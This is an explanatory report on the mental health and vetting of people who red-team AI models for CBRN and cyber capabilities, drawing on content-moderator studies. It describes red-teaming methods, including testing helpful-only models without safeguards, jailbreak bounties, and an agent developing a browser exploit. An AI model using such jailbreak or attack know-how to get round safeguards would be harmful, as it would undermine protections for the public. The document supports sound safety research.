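# Protecting and vetting the people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities

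## The people who test AI models for dangerous capabilities

Before an AI company releases a powerful new model, it tries to find out whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack. A hazardous evaluation tests whether a model can give meaningful help with such an attack. Software runs many of these tests on its own, but people still write the questions, play the attacker and decide whether what the model produced would work.

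Human testers matter more than one would expect from the tables of benchmark scores. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, concluded that its Mythos 5.1 model could not replace the rare expertise that a novel chemical or biological weapon requires. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion, found that most of it depended on people trying to get dangerous help from the model. It is therefore worth asking how this work affects the testers and whether they could misuse it.

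### What the work consists of

Part of the job is writing and marking tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's public report on how it tested the model, describes a biology test called TroubleshootingBench. PhD scientists wrote out laboratory procedures they had used themselves. If they adapted a procedure from a publication, they had to change several steps so that the model could not answer from memory. For each procedure, the scientist wrote three questions, each about an experiment that fails because of a small mistake. Independent experts reviewed the resulting 156 questions on 52 procedures, and 12 PhD scientists took the test so that OpenAI could compare the model with people. Astra scored 48.4%, compared with 36.4% for the expert at the 80th percentile.

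An annotator is a person who writes, labels or grades prompts and model outputs. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the annotator handles know-how that nobody has put online, not gruesome material. The test is valuable because that know-how is unpublished, so a leak would ruin the test.

A red-teamer plays an adversary and tries to draw harmful output from a model. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to American war games of the Cold War, in which some soldiers played the Soviet side. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic brought in specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. Each specialist developed a catastrophic scenario with the model and then gave two scores, one for uplift and one for feasibility. The uplift score ran from 0, for help no better than a textbook or a simple web search, to 4, for insight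 that only a few world-leading experts could offer. The feasibility score ran from 0, for a plan with critical errors at several steps, to 3, for one that a motivated expert could carry out without significant changes.

The testers generally used a helpful-only version, which lacks the safeguards that make the released model refuse, because refusals hide what the model can do. The biology experts' median score for uplift was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while those who didn't carried the errors forward, so the company has to be selective about whom it hires as testers.

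Demand for such people is not fading. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's report on its November model, which covers two scenarios with 16 participants each. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.

Cyber red-teaming can look more like office work. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes this work at Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers. One test set contains 1,849 human-written prompts. Graders judge how harmful a request is before they read the model's reply, because a harmless reply makes the request look innocent in hindsight. A second score measures how much closer the reply brought the user to doing damage.

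Cyber specialists also assess agents, which are models that use software tools on their own for hours. At OpenAI, in-house experts watched Astra try to break into a web browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory setting. They could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not give the model ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the real product's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Without their check, OpenAI would have credited the model with beating a harder target than it had. The experts also learned of unrepaired flaws in widely used software. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers and left the product names, which the experts know, out of its report.

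### Who does it, and on what terms

Some of these people work for AI laboratories. In 2026, OpenAI advertised for a *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, at $158,400 to $320,000 a year plus equity. It asks for at least eight years of technical CBRN experience and someone "resilient and thoughtful when engaging with sensitive, high-stakes material," and it runs background checks. Laboratories also draw on their in-house scientists. Anthropic had its STEM Fellows red-team a model for the first time with Mythos 5.1. Employees typically have secure jobs, but Gillespie and colleagues point out that they may not be able to refuse when their employer asks them to red-team.

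Laboratories also bring in specialist organisations. For Astra, OpenAI used SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a security company that tests models' offensive cyber skills. Four private red-teaming organisations looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals. These outside testers can see things the public can't. The four red-teaming organisations, for instance, were told which layer of the safeguards had blocked them. Outside testers can also report results that are unfavourable to the laboratory. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this earlier OpenAI model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best performers.

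Government bodies also test models, especially the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI was already working with government entities and national laboratories on biology in 2025, and while preparing for Astra it committed to having government agencies test that model's capabilities. These testers often have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute that may need an extra chemist for such a short test should vet the chemist in advance.

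Data vendors, which recruit hourly workers for AI developers, offer quite different jobs. Mercor's *Biology Expert (PhD)* post pays biologists $65 to $70 an hour to write expert prompts and grade the answers. The biologist is an independent contractor, works from home for 15 to 25 hours in a normal week, and can lose the project early if needs change. Mercor also pays up to $280 to anyone who refers a successful candidate. Its *AI Safety Red Teamer* post pays $70 to $84 an hour for adversarial testing on subjects that include cyber and biosecurity, and is open to people in the United States and most of Europe.

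Mercor asks the biologists for sound judgment about biosecurity, but neither advertisement mentions vetting or psychological support. There may still be some, since the laboratory commissioning the work may insist on its own. It is also unclear how much of this work is hazardous evaluation. The biology post might consist largely of ordinary life-science questions, with a few hazardous ones. Still, a virologist who takes it has far less protection than the salaried specialist at OpenAI, and may be reading some of the same material.

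Bug bounties pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, so those who find none may not be paid. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biological safety questions. OpenAI later doubled the reward.

### Two risks

Testing AI models for dangerous capabilities can harm the testers. Content moderators, who review material posted online and decide whether to remove it, have developed post-traumatic stress disorder and secondary traumatic stress, which is trauma symptoms caused by exposure to other people's suffering. Gillespie and colleagues think red-teamers may face something similar, as well as moral injury, a lasting guilt or shame from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something one believes is wrong. Moral injury might come from work like that of Anthropic's STEM Fellows, who had to try to design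 an agent capable of mass harm. Such a session need not involve graphic material, and one biologist might find it no worse than an ordinary day of technical reading while another can't stop thinking about it after work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) also lists precarious employment, a hazard unrelated to the content testers see, among the things that make red-teaming less safe.

The people who test models can also harm others. An insider is anyone with authorised access, whether employee, contractor or outside evaluator, and testing for dangerous capabilities gives insiders a good deal of sensitive material. Some of it is an information hazard, meaning true information that could enable harm if it spread. OpenAI, for example, keeps the details of its biological threat scenarios private for that reason but shares them with a few trusted third parties. An insider might leak or steal such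 material, or misuse the model itself. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only version of a model to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies could unintentionally carry one company's secrets to another. Someone could also coerce a well-meaning insider by threatening their family.

Falsified results get less attention than theft and may deserve more. Suppose one of Anthropic's chemistry experts had deliberately scored a capable model too low. Experts on an honest panel differed by three points on a four-point scale, so the false score would not have stood out, and such a small panel would have had few other scores to offset it.

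An insider-threat program is an organisation's combined measures to prevent, notice and respond to harm from insiders. One part is vetting, which means checking a person's identity, history and ties before and during their access to sensitive material. In graded vetting, the checks are deeper for people whose access could cause more harm. Another part is compartmentation, which means dividing material so that each person sees only what a task requires. American employers face a further complication because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a deemed export.

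Psychological screening means testing applicants or staff for signs that they are, or may become, unwell. It is distinct from vetting. Its usefulness depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the population that has the trait the test looks for.

Measures against one risk can make the other worse. Non-disclosure agreements, for example, are an obvious defence against leaks, and OpenAI's bounty applies one to every prompt, output and finding. But Gillespie and colleagues note that such agreements have historically kept workers from speaking up about their conditions, and that support from colleagues, family and friends may be among the best protections a red-teamer has. Testers lose some of that support when they can't tell family and friends why their work has upset them.

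### What anyone has measured

It would help to know how often these workers fall ill, and how often one of them leaks, steals or cheats. Nobody seems to have measured the rate of illness. Gillespie and colleagues found "little empirical research" on the psychological impact of red-teaming, and their own piece, an essay by Microsoft researchers, reports no new data. They cite one study in which red-teamers, moderators and data labellers faced similar psychological challenges, but that finding doesn't show how many of them get sick. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews that asked red-teamers in companies and universities what leaders do to support well-being. Such interviews can show what problems a worker has, but not how common those problems are.

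Little had changed by February 2026, when *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) again described psychological research on red-teamers as limited. The participants in that study were people targeted by stereotypes, not weapons chemists. Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues (2026), in *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation*, proposed a workshop to work out principles for "effective, humane red teaming", which suggests that the field did not yet have them.

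The rate of insider incidents is unknown. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by outside evaluators unlikely, but they base this on reasoning about what evaluators could do rather than on a count of actual leaks. The companies would hold the records, and they have little incentive to disclose how their red teams work. The lack of published incidents is therefore only weak evidence that none have happened.

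### Judging evidence from other occupations

So most of the evidence has to come from people in other jobs, such as moderators, soldiers, laboratory scientists and officials with security clearances. Some of these jobs are much better comparisons than others, and three questions help to identify them.

1. Is the exposure similar? A moderator watches real people suffer. A biologist grading a protocol reads technical prose about harm that has not happened. A red-teamer in a role-play invents the harm, which may be worse or better.
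2. Are the employment terms similar? An hourly contractor whose project can end next week has reasons to hide distress that a salaried employee may not have. The contractor may also have less loyalty to lose, and an employer who barely knows them.
3. Is the access similar? Someone who can talk to a model without safeguards, or who knows of an unrepaired flaw in a popular browser, could do damage that a moderator could not. A cleared official with secret files is the closer match.

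How much each answer matters depends on the risk. Exposure and terms matter most for illness, while access hardly matters. For theft or sabotage, access matters most, and it makes little difference whether the material is upsetting. When two groups are a poor match, figures from one also tend to be less applicable to the other than explanations are. If moderators cope better when their colleagues support them, the same could easily be true of people who test models for nerve agent risks, even if the share who fall ill is completely different.

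## What studies of content moderators found

Psychologists have studied content moderators more than any other group of people who look at harmful material on a screen for a living. Studies have counted anywhere from about one in twenty to more than three in four moderators as unwell. Moderators' jobs differ a great deal, but much of that spread comes from how the researchers found their participants and what they asked them.

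### What "probable" means

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports the most careful measurements so far. The researchers, psychologists at the University of Washington, gave moderators standard questionnaires and gave some of them diagnostic interviews. On the PTSD questionnaire, people rate each symptom from 0 to 4, and a total of 27.5 or more counts as "probable" PTSD. Probable depression means a score of at least 10 out of 27 on a questionnaire covering nine symptoms.

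People with probable PTSD have answered a screening questionnaire much as people with the disorder do, but no clinician has examined them. A cutoff score low enough to catch most real cases will also flag some people who are exhausted, grieving or ill in another way. When the disorder is rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

Questionnaires can give much higher rates of PTSD than interviews. Of the 19 American moderators who had both, five passed the questionnaire's cutoff for PTSD, while the interviewers diagnosed one. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a reported rate of 26% would fall to about 5%. The ratio could easily be far off because it rests on five people, and some moderators may have written down things they would not tell an interviewer. Still, a rate of "probable PTSD" is likely well above the rate a clinician would find.

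### Two samples, one with a comparison group

The larger of the two samples had 166 moderators, who worked in countries such as India and the Philippines for international contractors. Most were men in their twenties. They spent an average of three hours a day on distressing material, and about two-thirds had reviewed content involving the physical or sexual abuse of children.

The smaller sample had 45 people in the Seattle area. Nineteen were moderators, and the other 26 were data labelers and technology support workers who did not expect their work to be distressing. The two groups had similar ages, incomes, working hours and education. Trainee clinical psychologists, supervised weekly, interviewed everyone and repeated the assessment three months later.

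| | International moderators (166) | US moderators (19) | US comparison group (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Probable depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Moderate or worse somatic symptoms | 68.7% | 89.5% | 50.0% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |
| PTSD at interview | no interviews | 1 person | nobody |
| Mood disorder at interview | no interviews | 3 people | nobody |

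Somatic symptoms are physical complaints such as headaches and stomach trouble. Gauthier and colleagues also report a PTSD rate of 47.8% for the international moderators. This is a share of the 90 people who reported a trauma serious enough to count towards a diagnosis, although they at one point describe it as a share of the whole sample.

These rates are higher than those for the general population, where Gauthier and colleagues put PTSD at no more than 8.4% in a given year and depression at no more than 10.4%. The comparison exaggerates the gap, though, because the population figures come from diagnostic interviews rather than questionnaires. The Seattle comparison group is a better benchmark because its members filled in the same questionnaires as the moderators. The moderators drank less than this group and did not differ significantly from it in PTSD or depression. They had more somatic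 symptoms, but that difference was no longer significant three months later.

In the interviews, the moderators had more severe PTSD symptoms than the comparison group, with an effect size of d = 1.50, meaning that the group averages were one and a half standard deviations apart. That is normally a huge difference, but here the moderators averaged only 5.61 on a scale that runs to 80, and the comparison group averaged 0.04. The interviewers rated symptoms only in people they judged to have a qualifying trauma, who were all 19 moderators and one of the 26 comparison workers. The other 25 were apparently counted as zeros. Yet 17 of the comparison workers had reported a qualifying trauma on the questionnaire, which covers trauma from any part of life. So the effect size partly reflects whose symptoms the interviewers rated. It was still 1.21 at three months.

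The other number is a relative risk of 8.22 for a current mood disorder, meaning that moderators were about eight times as likely to have one. It is based on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group. Calculating the ratio directly would mean dividing by zero, so the figure must depend on a statistical adjustment. One case among the comparison workers would have lowered the ratio to about four. If three of these 45 people had a mood disorder for reasons unrelated to their jobs, all three would be moderators about 7% of the time. After three months the groups no longer differed.

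The finding on lifetime depression is based on larger counts. Eleven of the 19 moderators had had major depression at some point, compared with seven of the 26 others, a relative risk of 2.15. But some of those episodes may have come before the job. People who have been depressed may also be more likely to become moderators, perhaps because they have fewer job options.

Microsoft paid for the research but, according to Gauthier and colleagues, had no part in its design, analysis or publication. They also say the research does not show that moderation causes mental illness.

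### The Middlesex surveys

Ruth Spence and her colleagues at Middlesex University in London began by interviewing 11 moderators whose work exposed them to child sexual abuse material (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2023, *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*). Ordinary situations that resembled the material brought on intrusive thoughts of it. Moderators avoided children and described becoming cynical, anxious or detached.

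Eleven interviews are too few to estimate a rate, so the group then ran surveys. The surveys used the CORE-10, ten questions about the past week that cover anxiety, depression, trauma, physical problems, daily functioning and risk to oneself. It measures general distress and can't diagnose PTSD.

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence, Bifulco and colleagues, 2024) reports the first survey, which recruited moderators through professional networks, social media and word of mouth. Of the 213 who began, 188 completed the CORE-10, a questionnaire on psychological distress, and 167 finished the survey. Some 34.6% had moderate to severe distress, and 47.6% scored 13 or more, a level associated with clinical depression. Only 6.9% were in the healthy range. Nobody knows how many moderators saw the invitation and ignored it, and those harmed by the job had more reason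 to respond.

*Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reduced that problem by surveying a single company, which provides moderation for the entertainment industry. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 replied. Moderate to severe distress affected 24.4% of them, though the abstract gives the figure as "over a quarter", and about 34% scored 13 or more. These lower rates would be expected if the open survey had attracted the worst affected. But these moderators were also younger, newer to the job and less often exposed to distressing content, which may also explain some of the difference. The company approved the final manuscript, which is a reason for some caution about the paper's interpretation, if not its numbers.

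Spence and DeMarco were surprised that half of the 89 moderators who had previously worked in customer support at the company said their wellbeing had improved since the move. The researchers suggest that a wellbeing service designed for moderators might explain the improvement. Another possible explanation is that customer support is an unpleasant job.

Later writers have reported these numbers imprecisely. Gauthier and colleagues give the first survey's sample as 167 when they cite its distress rate, although 188 people completed the distress scale. OSHwiki, an online encyclopedia from the European Union's workplace safety agency, reports that 25% to 50% of moderators score in ranges that indicate clinical depression or moderate to severe distress. That range mixes two thresholds on the same scale.

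Studies also disagree about the general population's average CORE-10 score. Spence and DeMarco cite 4.7, less than half their moderators' average of 10.7. A study of African moderators cites 9.9, which would put Spence and DeMarco's moderators only slightly above average. The lower figure is more plausible, since 9.9 would put the average adult just below the cutoff between non-clinical and clinical groups.

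### Moderators in Africa

*Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 people from 12 African countries and interviewed 15 of them. The research team included former moderators. Of the 134 people surveyed, 78 had moderated for TikTok, 49 for Meta and seven for neither. All the Meta moderators surveyed had left the job. The researchers did not approach current Meta moderators, who worked at a secret site and might have come under scrutiny for taking part.

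The moderators Abdelkadir and colleagues studied had an average CORE-10 score of 21.9, about twice the average at the company Spence and DeMarco studied. Of these moderators, 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, which Abdelkadir and colleagues defined as a score of about 20 or more. Spence and DeMarco evidently started their top band lower, because they sorted everyone into healthy, low-to-mild or moderate-to-severe. The gap between the two groups is therefore wider than a comparison of 55% with 24.4% suggests.

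Among the former Meta moderators, 78% were above the threshold. The paper gives 47% for TikTok moderators, but its counts (14 of 44 current moderators and 16 of 34 former ones) come to 38%.

Abdelkadir and colleagues conclude that African moderators are worse off than moderators elsewhere. They may well be right, but the comparison is weaker than it looks. Their global average comes from Spence and DeMarco's data on a single company. They recruited their own participants through flyers in online groups for moderators, when moderators in the region had formed a union and were suing their employers. The groups probably drew people with grievances, though those grievances may be justified.

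Former TikTok moderators scored 21.1 on average, and current ones 17.2. Abdelkadir and colleagues interpret this as trauma that lasts or deepens after people leave. The difference could also arise because the most distressed people leave first. Unemployment also seems to contribute, since former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't.

In the interviews, moderators described their working conditions in more detail. Many had moved to another country on short-term permits that expired, and they blamed their employers for not renewing them. One man said he felt afraid whenever he saw a police officer, because an officer who stopped him would ask for money. Others could not go home to visit their families. Managers tracked how much of each hour moderators spent in the system, so some moderators refreshed an empty queue to keep their recorded time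 up. Non-disclosure agreements stopped them from telling anyone what they had seen, and those who moderated sexual material feared what people would think of them if they talked about it.

### The lawsuits

Moderators have taken these complaints to court for years. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who had developed PTSD on the job, according to a Verge report cited by Spence, Bifulco and colleagues. In July 2021 a judge approved a settlement of such claims, which Reuters valued at $85 million. That ended the case without a ruling on whether the work had caused the illness. In January 2024, however, a Spanish court found that one moderator's mental health condition was due to work. In a newer Spanish case, a union wants a court to cancel 2,062 redundancies at a Meta contractor, according to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator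 layoffs* (2026).

The biggest dispute is in Kenya. Sama, an outsourcing company based in San Francisco, did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa from Nairobi (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*). In December 2024 The Guardian reported that doctors had diagnosed severe PTSD in more than 140 Facebook moderators there. These diagnoses are stronger evidence than a questionnaire, but they can't show how common PTSD is among moderators in general because the people examined were not a random sample.

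In one of the Kenyan suits, 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The wider dispute was continuing in November 2026, when The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The central issue is whether Meta can disclaim responsibility for people it never formally employed (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

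AI companies that use contractors from data vendors such as Mercor could face the same question. According to OSHwiki, workplace safety law in the European Union generally does not protect the self-employed.

### Exposure or working conditions

Spence and her colleagues find that moderators' distress rises with their exposure to disturbing content. Gauthier and colleagues doubt that the amount of exposure is the main problem, and emphasize workplace culture, pressure and coping. Shorter sessions will do little for AI testers whose main trouble is their manager or their contract.

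Spence and DeMarco have the clearest evidence on exposure. After adjusting for age, sex, location and time in the job, they found that moderators who saw distressing content every day averaged 16.9 on the CORE-10, a measure of distress, compared with 12.7 for those who saw it weekly or monthly and 12.3 for those who saw it less often. Secondary trauma followed the same pattern. This looks more like a step than the dose-response effect Spence and DeMarco describe, because daily exposure goes with more distress but frequency makes hardly any difference below that level.

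Gauthier and colleagues instead asked whether more hours of exposure a day were associated with more illness, and found no significant link in either sample. But nearly all their moderators were already exposed daily, typically for two or three hours and seldom for much more than four, perhaps because employers set limits. Going from two hours to four may matter less than going from once a month to every day, in which case both teams are right. Gauthier and colleagues accept that longer hours might show a stronger effect.

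The African survey lends some support to the view that exposure contributes to distress. Abdelkadir and colleagues rated moderators' exposure on a seven-step scale, from rare to several times a day. Distress rose by 0.9 points with each step after they allowed for employment, medication and other factors. At that rate, the two ends of the scale would differ by about five points, similar to the gap between former moderators with and without a new job.

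The best evidence that working conditions matter comes from Spence's group. In the 2024 survey, moderators with daily exposure scored 3.4 points higher on distress than those exposed less than monthly. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues then adjusted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about distressing content, whether they heard how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. The gap fell to 1.1 points and was no longer significant. Exposure accounted for less than 3% of the variation in distress, while the three added factors accounted for about 23%.

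That result has at least two explanations. Perhaps the moderators who see the worst content also work in the worst-run teams, and the way those teams are run causes their distress. Or perhaps the content causes the distress, which then leads moderators to stop talking to their colleagues and feel guilty about breaks. In the second case, adjusting for colleagues and breaks would hide a real effect of exposure by removing part of the harm being measured. We can't tell which explanation is right from a survey taken at one moment. Spence, Bifulco and colleagues concede that trouble with breaks may be a symptom of distress.

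The study by Gauthier and colleagues has the same problem. They tested hours of exposure alongside the number of intrusive memories people had and how upsetting those memories were. If disturbing content harms people by giving them intrusive memories, holding those memories constant makes the content look harmless.

The case for workplace culture is also weaker than the paper's abstract implies. Moderators who rated their workplace culture as poor were more depressed in both samples, with standardised coefficients of -0.16 and -0.32. (A coefficient of -0.32 means that moderators who rated their workplace one standard deviation higher scored about a third of a standard deviation lower on depression.) But culture had no significant link with PTSD in either sample, and none of the workplace measures predicted PTSD or depression three months later. Depression may also cause people to rate their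 workplace more negatively.

The factors that did predict later illness were mostly personal. Negative automatic thoughts, such as "I'm a loser", predicted both PTSD (0.64) and depression (0.68) at three months. Avoidant coping, which means dealing with stress through denial, distraction or drink, also predicted both (0.50 and 0.34). Recent stress predicted depression (0.41). These are strong relationships, but thinking "I'm a loser" is very nearly a symptom of depression, and the analysis does not appear to adjust for how ill people were to begin with. The results may partly reflect people who were depressed at the first interview and still depressed at the second. They also don't establish whether an employer could select staff on such traits.

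None of these studies followed moderators from before their first day. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the outsourcing company TaskUs, came closest. It tracked 311 of the company's moderators from their first three months in the job, and 131 of them into their second year or close to it. Average secondary traumatic stress barely changed, from 21.1 to 21.5 to 21.2 on a scale of 10 to 50. If exposure steadily wore people down, we would expect a rise.

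It might not have appeared because TaskUs had screened these moderators psychologically before hiring them and gave them a resilience programme. There was no group without the programme to compare them with. The moderators who were doing worst may also have left. Savio and colleagues, who all work for TaskUs, could not establish how many of the missing 180 had quit.

Daily exposure probably does some harm, and working conditions probably matter at least as much. The regressions aren't the only reason to think conditions matter. A moderator with an expired permit has reason to fear the police regardless of what they viewed that day. A company could test the effect of exposure better by changing its exposure limits in some teams before others and comparing the teams. Gauthier and colleagues call for research along these lines.

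None of the people in these studies carried out hazardous evaluations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could develop similar problems, but they infer this from research on moderators. The links with stress and isolation are more likely to apply to red-teamers than the rates of problems found among moderators.

The comparison group in Gauthier's study, made up of data labelers and support staff, may be the closest match for a biologist who writes and grades test questions. They saw little or nothing graphic, yet 31% had probable depression and 38.5% drank at hazardous levels. Some dealt with frustrated customers all day, which a biologist does not. But an AI company shouldn't assume that its testers are fine just because the material they read is dry.

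## How red-teaming differs from moderation

Content moderators judge material that other people have made, while red-teamers try to get a model to produce harmful material. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Sachin Pendse and colleagues, mostly at Northwestern University, argue that red-teaming can therefore harm people in ways that moderation doesn't. If they are right, research on moderators doesn't cover all the ways that testing AI models can harm people. But they mostly had racist, violent and sexual output in mind, and some of their argument applies poorly to someone grading a model's chemistry protocol.

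### The argument

Pendse and colleagues begin by noting that red-teamers, like moderators, repeatedly see disturbing material, and that many moderators are unwell. They exaggerate how many, writing that 93.1% of the moderators in Spence's first survey had moderate to severe distress. The actual figure was 34.6%, and 93.1% is the share who fell anywhere outside the healthy range.

A red-teamer also takes part in creating the harmful material. The red-teamer plays a malicious user, thinks up harms that such a user might cause, and gets the model to produce the material. Then the red-teamer records what happened and how harmful it was, and starts again. Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor" and compare each part of it with an older occupation. Playing a malicious user is like acting. Constantly imagining new harms is like practising therapy, which can wear down a therapist's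 compassion. Recording the harm is like war photography, and the repetition is like moderation.

They think that taking part can do lasting damage because it changes how people see themselves. Someone who acts against their own values may suffer moral injury, even if they were only pretending. Someone who spends long enough in a role may struggle to separate it from themselves, and someone who is good at drawing out racist abuse may wonder what kind of person that makes them. Pendse and colleagues explain such guilt with the psychologist Tory Higgins's theory that people suffer when they fall short of their idea of who they ought to be.

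Gillespie and colleagues make a similar case. They quote a red-teamer who suggested a motto for the job: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." They also compare the "loss of self" that red-teamers may experience with that of undercover police officers, who regularly break rules for a good cause.

An obvious objection is that red-teamers hurt nobody and know they are talking to a program. Pendse and colleagues answer it with a virtual reality experiment and support the rest of the argument with research on soldiers and actors.

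### How far the comparisons hold

Several studies of American veterans found that those who had killed someone had more PTSD symptoms, even after the researchers adjusted for how much violence the veterans had been through. This is good evidence that taking part can be worse than watching. But if the harm came from causing a real death, the finding doesn't apply to red-teamers. Research on slaughterhouse workers, which Pendse and colleagues also cite, has the same problem, because the animals really die.

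Actors are a closer match for red-teamers, since the harm on stage isn't real. Some actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Others had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistook their characters' thoughts for their own. These are individual cases, so they show that such effects are possible but not how common they are. Actors use their whole body and may return to one role for weeks, whereas a red-teamer might type as an extremist for an hour and then move on. Often the red-teamer only sets the scene and the model speaks as the villain. An undercover officer who lives under a false name is an even weaker comparison.

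The virtual-reality experiment repeated Stanley Milgram's study of obedience, in which an experimenter told people to give a learner stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. In the new version, the learner was a computer character. Participants knew this but still showed physical and behavioural signs of stress. When the learner communicated only by text, the signs were weaker but still above baseline.

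This is the best of the three comparisons because the participants, like red-teamers, knew that nobody was suffering. Pendse and colleagues conclude that harmful acts in a simulation can cause "extended states of distress", but the reactions they describe are signs of stress during an experiment, not illness. Running a memory test in front of scientists might also raise someone's pulse slightly. Milgram's set-up also includes a victim. A red-teamer who draws racist abuse out of a chatbot may have a victim in mind too, but a biologist asking a cooperative model about a laboratory procedure isn't mistreating anyone in the conversation.

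Together, the comparisons make it plausible that role-play can upset people who know it is role-play, but they provide very little evidence about how many red-teamers it makes ill, or for how long.

### What red-teamers report

There is little direct evidence, and the papers presenting it are not fully independent of one another. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) reported moral injury among people who red-team, and both Gillespie and colleagues and Pendse and colleagues rely on that finding. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of all three papers.

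In the summer of 2023, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed models, and interviewed 22. They later held workshops with 14 people to check their conclusions. Nine survey respondents did some red-teaming, and only four of them did nothing else. Seven interviewees did some red-teaming, and one of them did nothing else.

One interviewee had read white supremacist blogs to learn how people there talk, and brought that knowledge back to the team. Zhang and colleagues also report that the better people were at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves. This is the clearest statement of guilt at being good at the job, but they don't report how many people felt it. It may be more convincing that one red-teamer liked working from a prepared list of prompts because they could think "okay, I didn't come up with this". If the same prompt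 is easier to send when somebody else wrote it, then part of what bothers people is having written it themselves, as Pendse and colleagues would predict.

The survey figures are less alarming. Respondents rated their sleep between fair and good on average, and nightmares or intrusive thoughts were rare, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale. These averages cover all 67 people, most of whom were moderators, so they don't show how the red-teamers were doing. Yet Pendse and colleagues cite this research, along with press accounts, when they write that red-teamers report nightmares and symptoms of PTSD. The red-teamers also had less exposure, typically spending 1.5 hours a day on the material without a break, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole sample.

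Moral injury was among the three problems, out of eleven, that workshop participants were least inclined to accept as accurate. This is weak evidence against the theory, because only one of the 14 participants described themselves as an AI tester, and that person was a volunteer.

In *Organization Matters*, Bixuan Ren and colleagues describe strain that comes from the employer. They interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Red teams tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. One red-teamer's boss hinted that the defenders should be allowed to win to avoid trouble later. Another interviewee said leaders were furious when the team's attacks worked too well and ordered the team to stop. Most companies offered no formal psychological support, so colleagues looked after each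 other or kept quiet. One person felt partly to blame for the harm to colleagues' mental health.

The toll was greatest for people who worked with images and video, especially those who labelled graphic or pornographic output to train other systems, which is effectively moderation. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, 37% of respondents did more than one of the three kinds of work. The distinction Pendse and colleagues draw between watching and taking part is therefore blurry in practice, and some of the distress researchers find among red-teamers may come from watching.

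### One session, before and after

Of all this research, only *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* measured people before and after they red-teamed. Sieun Kim and colleagues recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that many Koreans look down on. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to express prejudice against people like them. The researchers had turned away seven volunteers who showed signs of trauma.

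Distress and negative feelings rose, and participants became more conscious of the stigma against their group. Their opinion of themselves didn't change significantly. Their opinion of their group fell, but the change was barely significant (p = 0.049) and could be due to chance, since it was one of ten comparisons.

Kim and colleagues calculated the effect size for distress, 1.08, by dividing the average change by the spread of the changes, not by the spread of the scores. Its high value therefore reflects how consistently distress rose across participants more than how much it rose. Five people reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One described a pounding heartbeat, and others felt hurt, drained or ashamed.

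Participants also benefited. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and most were keen to take part again. They enjoyed becoming skilled at something difficult, felt more able to question what an AI model told them, and thought they were protecting other people from the same prejudice. Participants often felt proud and hurt at the same time. One was sad to read the model's replies but proud to have carried out a complete attack, and another was angry at having succeeded so well. Failing could be a relief, because the model had refused to insult them. But the one participant who never succeeded felt ashamed of having tried so hard to get a chatbot to call him inferior.

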